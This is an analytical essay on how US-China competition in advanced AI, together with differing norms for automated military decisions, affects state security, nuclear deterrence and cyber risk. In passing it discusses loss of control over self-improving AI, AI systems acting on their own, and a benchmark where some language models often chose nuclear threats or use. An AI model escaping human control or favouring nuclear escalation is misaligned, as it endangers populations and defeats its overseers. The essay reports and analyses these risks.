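# How a State's Security Changes When a Rival With Different Norms Leads in Advanced AI

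## The question, the states involved and the basic concepts

States judge their safety by what other states can do to them and how those states are likely to behave. Advanced AI affects both. The term covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Researchers disagree about when either will arrive, but part of the problem already exists because armed forces use weaker systems to process intelligence, detect targets and steer drones.

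Suppose two states patrol the same disputed strait. One has the better AI and lets it classify an approaching ship, choose a response and order a warning shot, all within a few seconds. The other has weaker AI and requires an officer to approve each step. Neither has become more hostile. How has the second state's security changed?

A state's security changes partly because its rival can do more. The rival can see further, react faster and perhaps break into the state's networks. The rival also decides differently. It no longer has an officer between the sensor and the gun who might hesitate or pick up a radio, and that would be true even if both navies ran identical software. A state's norms for automated decisions (its rules and habits about which decisions machines may take) can therefore vary independently of the quality of its machines. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an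 AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

### Washington, Beijing and a state that buys its AI

The United States leads in advanced AI and fears losing that lead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But at the end of that year, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) still described the dominant American view as wanting to keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require racing to build superintelligence. By 2026 Rendall and colleagues found that the idea of an AI race had taken hold, quoting President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

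China already faces a stronger rival in the United States, and Chinese strategists have reasons to distrust how it will use its strength. Katzke and Futerman argue that China and Russia have clear grounds for alarm when figures such as Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, call on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". American practice is not reassuring either. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal describes how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that American limits on automated force depend on the outcome of a dispute between the Pentagon and its supplier.

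China has also stated its own aims, which Qi (2026), of Peking University, describes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*. President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, which are to reach basic modernisation by 2035 and world-class standing by mid-century. China also has a civilian goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, as Meserole (2018) noted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*. In its Global AI Governance Initiative and its position paper on military AI, Qi writes, Beijing asks all states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and keep it under human control. It wants states to write the rules at the United Nations, and it says that it does not seek an AI arms race. In late 2024 Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons.

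Declarations of this kind are weak evidence of what a government will do under pressure. Qi acknowledges that neither side is willing to appear weak in military AI and that each tends to answer the other's deployments with equal or greater effort. Still, the stated aims fit what some outsiders observe. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers pursuing other lines of progress, partly because industry constraints leave them little choice and partly because Beijing's policy favours those lines. A state can compete hard to modernise its army with AI without betting on a single breakthrough.

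The third point of view belongs to a state that leads in neither chips nor models and buys its AI from one of the two powers. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to hold some part of the supply chain and so depend less on Washington and Beijing. He doubts that this will work if progress keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital. Such a state has to worry about its supplier as well as its enemies. Segal warns that large technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over an ordinary matter such as taxation.

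Malaysia is not competing to lead in advanced AI, but the competition affects who may rent its data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a US Commerce Department rule took effect on November 19, 2026, requiring licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The same newspaper reported that Malaysia would put its data centres on alert over firms on the American blacklist, and that data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand.

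### Three kinds of lead

People use the word "lead" for different things, so "China is months behind" and "China has caught up" can both be defensible. A state leads in model capability if its best systems can do more than its rivals'. It leads in domestic adoption if its firms, offices and armed forces use AI more. It leads in supply if other states depend on it for chips, computing services or models.

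In model capability the United States is ahead, by a margin that depends on the yardstick. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many test results into one index, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how the release upset policymakers who had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so that comparison has aged.)

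The best American and Chinese AI models seem almost equal in test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a difference of 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These percentages deserve some suspicion because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum score on a test, so a small difference in score can accompany a large difference in ability on harder work.

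Government testers found roughly that pattern in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 41 known flaws in the software engine behind the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers call these results preliminary, and they cover only hacking, but they probably matter more to a defence ministry than a general ranking does.

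Some of China's AI capability comes from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China could build from its own chips, talent and data from what it gains through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted that distillation could undercut American chip controls. Relying on distillation also leaves the follower vulnerable to restrictions by the leader. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.AI. Washington therefore cannot tell from a seven-month gap how far behind China would be if American firms slowed down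 or cut off access to their models.

The American advantage in compute, the chips and computing power that train and run the models, is much wider. Segal gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15 percent. Those figures, from May 2025, are old for this field, but spending since then has hardly favoured China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend just over $53 billion across three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The November rule affects China where it is already weak. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas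 computing power.

Adoption is harder to compare. The AI Index, as Caixin Global summarises it, puts China ahead in robots and the United States far ahead in private investment. Segal says that China's Communist Party has a settled relationship with technology firms, which speeds the flow of AI to the armed forces, while the US government quarrels with its suppliers. Qi says that both countries have already built AI into many of their weapons and support systems. This evidence doesn't establish which country leads in adoption, but adoption may matter most if AI progress stays gradual. Katzke and Futerman observe that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading it through the economy, regardless of who invented it first.

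American firms provide the most advanced chips and the strongest closed models, which customers use through the supplier's own service. Chinese firms are best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Axios reported that one of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3, cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it. An American supplier can suspend a buying state's account, but Moonshot cannot recall a model that a foreign ministry already runs on its own machines. The ministry still needs chips to run the model, and those may well be American.

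### Anarchy, the balance of power and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call the world of states anarchic, meaning that no government has authority over states, not that the world is chaotic. A state that fears a neighbour has no police to call and can rely only on its own strength and whatever allies it can find.

The balance of power is the distribution of strength among states. When one state grows strong enough to frighten the rest, they usually arm themselves or band together. A large enough lead in AI might end this balancing. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive strategic advantage (a superiority so large that it could impose its will even on nuclear powers) could turn anarchy into hierarchy, with itself at the top. Even without such an advantage, AI makes the balance hard to judge. Inspectors cannot count AI the way they count aircraft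 and missiles, and the tests meant to measure it are imprecise, so two governments may look at the same evidence and each believe that it would win a war.

Such uncertainty feeds the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond. In Meserole's account, a state unsure of its rival's intentions builds up its forces as a precaution, the rival mistakes this for aggression and builds up too, and both end up nearer to a war that neither wanted. New weapons have often made the dilemma worse. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody was sure how armies would use them until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, each side was unsure how powerful the other's missiles would become. With AI, states are unsure both how powerful the technology will become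 and how rivals will use it. Differing norms add to the uncertainty, because satellite photographs of a drone base don't show whether the drones are set to wait for permission.

Qi thinks the term "security dilemma" is too mild for the present case. In the textbook version, both states would be content with the status quo if they could trust each other. He thinks China and the United States both want to use AI to change the status quo in their own favour.

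### Whether restraint can hold

Some simple game theory helps show how much that disagreement matters. Two states, A and B, each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and each payoff reflects everything the state cares about, including how it fares compared with its rival.

Prisoner's dilemma:

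| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Trust dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers in the trust dilemma come from Katzke and Futerman. They print the two unequal cells in the opposite order, which fits their argument only if B's payoff comes first. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that a state that races alone gets 12 instead of 2.

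In the prisoner's dilemma, state A does better by racing whether state B holds back (12 rather than 10) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, though each would get 10 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a state that fully trusted its rival to hold back would still do better by racing.

In the trust dilemma, A still races if it expects B to race. But if A expects B to hold back, it does best by holding back too, because restraint then yields 10 and racing yields 2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one in two. Katzke and Futerman conclude more generally that the worse a race looks compared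 with restraint, the less assurance each side needs to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing alone is worth only 2 because the winner would have risked an attack by its rival, the loss of control over its own system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Their argument appeals only to governments' self-interest. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers losing control and falling under China's power equally ruinous, so it builds because 10 percent is the smaller risk. If it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent, the same reasoning would lead it to stop.

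The argument depends on both governments being pessimistic about victory. A government that felt sure it could control its system, and that its rival would not strike first, might well write 12 in that cell, and one such government is enough to prevent mutual restraint. Qi describes two powers seeking advantage in a "classic zero-sum dynamic", which sounds much more like the first table. But he is writing about military AI in general, whereas Katzke and Futerman make their claim only for superintelligence and concede that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed. Washington and Beijing could be in a prisoner's dilemma over drones and a trust dilemma over superintelligence at the same time.

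## When a lead in AI becomes a security threat

In both of those tables, the value of racing alone depends on what a lead in AI would let a state do to others. The largest proposed prize is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as being able to achieve "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses his definition because a race needs a point at which one side has won. The paper argues that if AI confers no such advantage, the losers can still resist together and may eventually catch up.

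Most leads fall far short of this. An ordinary military edge helps a state win particular battles, or win them with fewer losses. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it had learned early to use drones, but drones didn't let it dictate terms to Russia. Growth in national power is broader and slower. If a state's economy grows two percentage points faster than its rival's, it gains nearly 50 percent on the rival over twenty years, which leaves the rival time to copy it, find allies or rearm.

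*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a gap that widens faster than the follower can close it, because the leader's progress in AI, use of AI and investment reinforce one another. The leader does not conquer the follower, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political or military dominance.

A state also faces dangers from AI that have little to do with who leads. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power more generally, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, act on its own, or cause instability as states compete for it. Only the first two require a rival to be ahead. An amateur with a capable open-weight model could endanger the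 leading state as easily as any other.

### The argument that a lead is decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest case that a lead in AI could be decisive in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than ten years. He thinks the leader would gain the ability to cripple much of an enemy's forces by hacking, swarms of autonomous drones, impenetrable missile defences, and an economy growing by tens of percent a year.

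For this to amount to a decisive strategic advantage, four things must be true:

1. The gap between the leader and the laggard grows large.
2. The leader converts its better AI into military or economic power.
3. It does so before the laggard can catch up, steal the technology or copy it.
4. The resulting power defeats nuclear retaliation.

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion a 24 percent chance. That is still high for an outcome as serious as world domination. The premises also tend to be correlated, since very fast progress would make all of them more likely. Katzke and Futerman, who accept the argument only to argue against racing to build superintelligence, think it holds only if superintelligence brings an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If progress were gradual, other states would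 start their own projects and keep up.

### Whether the gap grows large

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that whether AI gives its owner a decisive advantage may depend on how far ahead the owner is. AI at level 30 might dominate AI at level 15 without dominating AI at level 29. Advocates of racing often seem to assume that AI at some level of capability gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including those just one level below.

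If they are right, today's lead is probably too small. The average gap of seven months for Chinese models covers only those that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China also runs unpublished models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. Catching up also tends to be easier than leading, because each advance at the frontier takes more computing power and data, while the follower can learn from the leader's models.

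The gap could grow if AI took over much of the work of improving AI. Sytsma's model shows how. Two blocs start level, and one of them gets a head start of between three months and two years. The model then follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. Left alone, each gap usually shrinks as the follower imitates and invests. But better AI also encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. As long as hardware is plentiful, and better AI does not directly speed up the making of still better AI, the leader pulls away when

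β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens its use. The two λs are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and in use would shrink on their own. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, the product of β and ρ (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) is larger than the product of the two λs (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so an early lead grows. In another, the product of β and ρ (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005) is smaller than the product of the λs (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625), so the blocs converge.

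In an intelligence explosion, better AI directly speeds up AI research, so the gap in quality can widen without the loop between use and learning. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values and counted those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In 96 percent of these roughly 2,000 extreme cases, the AI was improving itself. Only two cases reached that income gap purely through the loop between use and learning, because wider use soon ran into a shortage of hardware.

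Depending on the scenario, between 39 and 62 percent of runs ended in a hundredfold gap, and only 20 to 24 percent returned to parity. In the rest, the gap widened, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew every value evenly from a wide range, and nobody has data for several of them. The upper limit for self-improvement, which drives most of the dramatic results, rests on the simplifying assumptions that half of all software progress counts and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

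Even readers who distrust the percentages can use one result. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years made the final gap more extreme but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. A government worried about falling permanently behind should therefore track how much AI is speeding up AI research at least as closely as how many months separate the rivals' models.

An intelligence explosion could also leave the leader without a decisive strategic advantage. That advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the most powerful systems, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that control is least likely when each generation of AI hurriedly builds the next. If control were lost, the laggard would face powerful AI systems that nobody controls, which would be worse than facing a powerful rival.

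### Whether capability converts into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and examines how it would affect the balance between the United States and China. It proposes five mechanisms: faster growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and political upheaval caused by the other four. None automatically makes a state dominant. The AI has to perform tasks that matter, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. A leader could also lose power through these mechanisms, most obviously if it lost control of its AI systems or its political system broke down.

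The political scientist James Fearon describes the difficulty of turning AGI's ideas into military power in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned. If AGI worked out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly, people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of details, and an army would have to learn to use the drones. The people involved want different things and don't share everything they know. More intelligence doesn't remove that problem, and the organisational obstacles can be as hard to overcome in an advanced state as in a backward one.

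Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes between AGI deciding more wisely than a human commander and deciding faster. Wiser decisions can help only so much in war, because the enemy is trying to spoil the plan and, if sensible, avoids being predictable. A defender who can guard only one of two mountain passes, and chooses by tossing a coin, will be at the right pass half the time however clever the attacker is. Weisiger notes that Germany's 1940 attack on France, which looks like genius in hindsight, could have ended with the attacking army cut off and encircled if the Allies had understood the plan sooner. AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

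Speed may matter more. Weisiger accepts that drone swarms could overwhelm local defences by acting faster than people, and that constant surveillance could make it impossible for an army to hide. But in Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even netting. Both sides lose equipment quickly, so an army with superb AI would still depend on how fast its factories could replace its losses. Fearon guesses that if both sides had AGI, the defender would have the advantage, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory.

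*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to expect that a modest difference in ability can matter a great deal once it crosses some threshold. Some military situations contain a trap, a move that looks attractive until one thinks far enough ahead. If the danger appears only at the tenth decision, a system that plans reliably twelve decisions ahead can set the trap, and one that plans eight ahead will fall into it. Improving from six to eight would have made no difference. However, the fog of war may prevent anyone from planning reliably that far ahead.

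Pruet and colleagues also ask whether a state with ten times its rival's computing power would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. Nobody knows. They suggest measuring how long a government would need to redirect its country's chips to national purposes in an emergency. By that measure, the American lead in compute may be worth less than it looks, because private companies own the chips and use them to serve customers.

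The objections to the idea that a lead in AI easily becomes a security threat are strongest where AI needs factories, trained soldiers or political consent, and weaker where the software itself is the weapon.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the lead in hacking

Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top one percent. Whoever had the model might find and exploit enough weaknesses in an enemy's networks to carry out what he called a "splendid first cyber strike".

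In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, or turn known weaknesses into working attacks, and put the model about seven months ahead of trend. It remained unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws.

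An attacker needs both skills, so the evidence supports a sudden lead in one part of hacking, not an ability to break into any computer. Even so, a rival could take a long time to catch up. Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in this skill. If Chinese developers stayed their usual seven months behind the trend, they would match Mythos about fourteen months after it appeared, in the middle of 2027. This estimate is rough because the Chinese figure comes from a general index of ability, but it fits with Kimi K3's weak results in the British and American hacking tests. Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary ability in narrow areas, and they give hacking as an example.

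How Anthropic used its lead also matters. The model belonged to the company, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon, rather than to the American government. Anthropic first used it for defence, and once a software maker repairs a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, including American ones. A government with exclusive control of such a system might have kept the flaws secret to exploit in a crisis. By June Anthropic had released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

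Nobody has yet shown that cyberattacks of this kind can disarm a country. Weisiger observes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber capability. He expects AGI to make cyberattacks more effective, but not to get past air gaps, which physically separate critical systems from outside networks. For now, a lead like Mythos's looks most useful for espionage, sabotage and the opening hours of a war.

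### Whether the laggard has time to respond

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares how fast AI progress turns into an advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the threatened state is exposed for a period. This can happen even when AI progress is slow, if the state's bureaucracy is slower still.

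The effect of a lead in AI on security depends heavily on whether the lagging state notices what the leader is doing with it. If the leader covered the seabed with sensors or built a vast missile defence, satellites and spies would detect the work long before it was finished. But if it only used better AI to analyse satellite pictures and intercepted signals that it already collected, rivals might see no change at all, as Winter-Levy points out. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* expects strategic surprise from AGI only once a state has built it into its military capabilities. In intelligence analysis, that step may require little more than new software.

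The lagging state could also steal the leader's model, which could in principle erase a lead in capability overnight. On a widely used security scale from one to five, where five means withstanding a determined operation by a major state, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at two or three and doubt that they could reach four or five within months. The thief would still need the skill to improve the model and the chips to run it in large numbers, so theft would help China less than it would help a state with plenty of compute and poor models. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, is slower but doesn't require stealing the model itself. A state that expected both methods to fail might sabotage the leader's project, at great risk.

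Sytsma's results suggest that even extreme economic dominance would take time to achieve. In cases where self-improving AI gave the leader a hundredfold advantage, reaching that advantage took about ten years on average. A breakthrough in weapons could come much sooner, but the leader would then have to mass-produce the weapons while its rivals watched for them.

### Whether a lead can defeat nuclear retaliation

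Even if the gap grows large, the leader converts it into power, and the laggard runs out of time, a laggard with nuclear weapons still has a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Fearon argues that the stronger side usually wins a war between states without nuclear weapons, but that conflict between nuclear states is closer to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's, yet neither could safely invade it, even if China were richer or America more inventive.

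In the interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, who formerly worked on technology at the US National Security Council, describes three ways an attacker could block a second strike. It could destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down whatever the enemy fires back.

To destroy every enemy weapon, an attacker needs near-perfect reliability against each one. Suppose the enemy has 100 submarines, mobile launchers and other targets, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, it destroys all 100 only 37 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95 percent chance against each one. It also cannot rehearse on the real targets, so it could never be confident that these percentages were right.

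Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks almost all radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender can play submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. On land, AI could greatly shrink the area in which a mobile launcher might be hiding, but Lalwani lists inexpensive countermeasures such as dummy launchers and netting over roads. Winter-Levy thinks a single surviving submarine, which might carry up to 200 warheads, would probably deny the attacker a meaningful victory.

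An attacker might avoid this arithmetic by cutting communications, which would disable all 100 weapons at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack perhaps the most plausible way of preventing retaliation. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. States can also make these systems safer from hackers by isolating them more strictly and giving crews printed code tables in advance, though a force that could launch without further contact with its government would create other dangers.

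A perfect missile defence seems even less likely to Fearon. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys, and a nuclear bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. A desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. If submarines ever became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

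All these countermeasures take time, which is why the OpenAI paper's main example matters. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has advanced by a century. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to serve until late in this century. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected the fleet to face at the end of its service. The tenfold figure is an assumption rather than a forecast. But researchers are already using AI to look for new superconductors, which might make it practical to detect the magnetic trace of a submarine's hull. As of February 2026, they had confirmed no breakthrough.

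In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that AI could advance science faster than a state can adapt its weapons. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, a schedule that has worked until now because science has moved slowly enough. AI has already sped up progress in some fields. At the pace of progress before 2016, predictions of protein structures would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. In November 2025, Generous et al. knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they note that another state would keep such a discovery secret. They favor preparing many different ways to retaliate over trying to protect each existing weapon, and they admit that this could set off an arms race.

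Fearon seems right that a nuclear state that takes the threat seriously can keep some ability to retaliate. His argument is weaker for the years before the state has adapted, and for states with fewer weapons than the United States or Russia. In the example above, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each target would destroy all of them 82 percent of the time if there were 20 targets instead of 100. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists think in terms of "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. Beijing could see an American advance in finding launchers as the start of disarmament by force, even if Washington saw it as better intelligence.

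Most states have no nuclear weapons, so the state leading in AI doesn't need to defeat a second strike from them. For their safety, they rely on conventional forces or on an ally's promise to risk its own cities to defend them.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years, only the United States had atomic bombs. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its first until August 1949. If a technological lead readily leads to domination, the United States should have dominated its rivals during those years.

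The American atomic monopoly had its clearest success at the start, when Japan surrendered within days of the two bombings. But the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, and historians still argue over which mattered more. Evidence of later successes is thin. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946 under American and United Nations pressure. President Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, Truman moved B-29 bombers to Britain, but they had not been fitted to carry atomic bombs. The blockade failed mainly because of an airlift of food and coal.

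While it alone had nuclear weapons, the United States failed to get its way more often than it succeeded. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, kept control of Poland and backed the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Chinese Communists won a civil war against a government that the United States had supported. The monopoly did not even stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. The American bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can be sure that Stalin planned one.

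The four premises help explain why. The gap was very wide, since only the United States had the bomb. But the United States was slow to turn its lead into an arsenal. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later. Spies stole an American design for the Soviet Union, which copied it closely for its first bomb. That bomb came before 1953, the date American intelligence had thought most probable. Although the Soviet Union couldn't retaliate against American cities, its army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

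American leaders also held back for reasons that had little to do with capability. According to Winter-Levy, they doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they wanted neither another war nor to appear as the aggressor. A different government might have chosen otherwise. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard a lead is to exploit than of how safe a state is when a rival holds one.

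The United States had to make each atomic bomb from scarce material, whereas an AI developer can copy a model as often as its chips allow, so a lead in software might spread across a military in months. Weisiger nevertheless doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

### What a small lead threatens, and what needs a large one

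A lead of months is enough to threaten a state's secrets and networks, because an attacker may need only one working attack on a flaw the defender hasn't yet patched, even if it has no other advantage. Such a lead may also decide a short fight over limited stakes. Fearon thinks that whoever first exploits AGI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory or stop others from seizing it. He worries particularly that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could make those forces harder to find by dispersing and hiding them, but only if it did so in time.

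A hostile neighbour's small lead in AI is therefore a serious threat in itself to a state without nuclear weapons. If the state relies on a nuclear ally, it must also ask whether that ally would bid as high in Fearon's auction to defend another country's island as to defend its own capital.

Between nuclear powers, a small lead is dangerous mainly in a crisis. Fearon thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely and worries more that each side will fear that the other is going to strike first. Even a slightly better chance of finding the other's launchers would strengthen that fear. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that a state might attack preventively because it believed its rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

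A state needs a large lead in AI to conquer a nuclear power or force it to give up something vital. It would have to find nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, or disable the whole command system for long enough to prevent retaliation, and trust a plan that it had never been able to test. Lasting economic dominance requires a lead that keeps growing for years, either because AI improves AI or because profits pay for hardware that the follower can't match. A state that is seven months behind has good reason to repair its networks and hide its launchers now, but much less reason to act as though it might have to surrender when the next American or Chinese model comes out.

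## Rules for automated decisions, and why a difference in them matters

In another version of the disputed strait example, both navies have identical ships, sensors and software, so neither has a lead. One navy requires an officer to approve every shot, and its rival changes its own rules. If the first navy then becomes less safe, the rule change must be the reason.

A state's norms for automated decisions determine what machines may decide, how fast they may act, what checks apply, and who answers for the result. The table shows the norms the first navy might have on each point, and the looser or stricter ones its rival might have.

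| | First navy | Looser rival | Stricter rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the machine decide? | Which ships look hostile, and what response to propose | Which ships are hostile, and whether to fire | Which ships look hostile |
| How fast? | As fast as an officer can read a screen | Within a few seconds | Over several minutes |
| What checks apply? | An officer approves each shot | An officer can interrupt | The captain and headquarters both approve |
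| Who answers? | The officer who approved | The captain who switched the system on | Headquarters |

A state's rules can be loose on one question and strict on another. For example, it might let its machines choose targets freely but court-martial any captain whose machine chooses a target badly.

### Capability, law and the model's training

An admiral can change the norm in a day by ordering every captain to switch the ship's air defences from manual to automatic, but the order doesn't change what the system can do.

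Norms also differ from written law. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are a Pentagon policy, which the defence secretary can rewrite. Senator Mark Kelly wants to make human judgment in the use of force a legal requirement, through a Senate bill called the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. But even where the law requires an officer's approval, a navy's officers may habitually approve whatever the screen shows.

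A state's rules for automated decisions are separate from the tendencies a model acquires in training. Two navies could install the same model, and only one might let it fire. A model's country of origin also reveals little about its tendencies. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put nuclear-policy questions to eight language models. The two that most often chose nuclear threats or nuclear use, GLM and DeepSeek, came from Chinese developers, but so did ERNIE, which chose them least.

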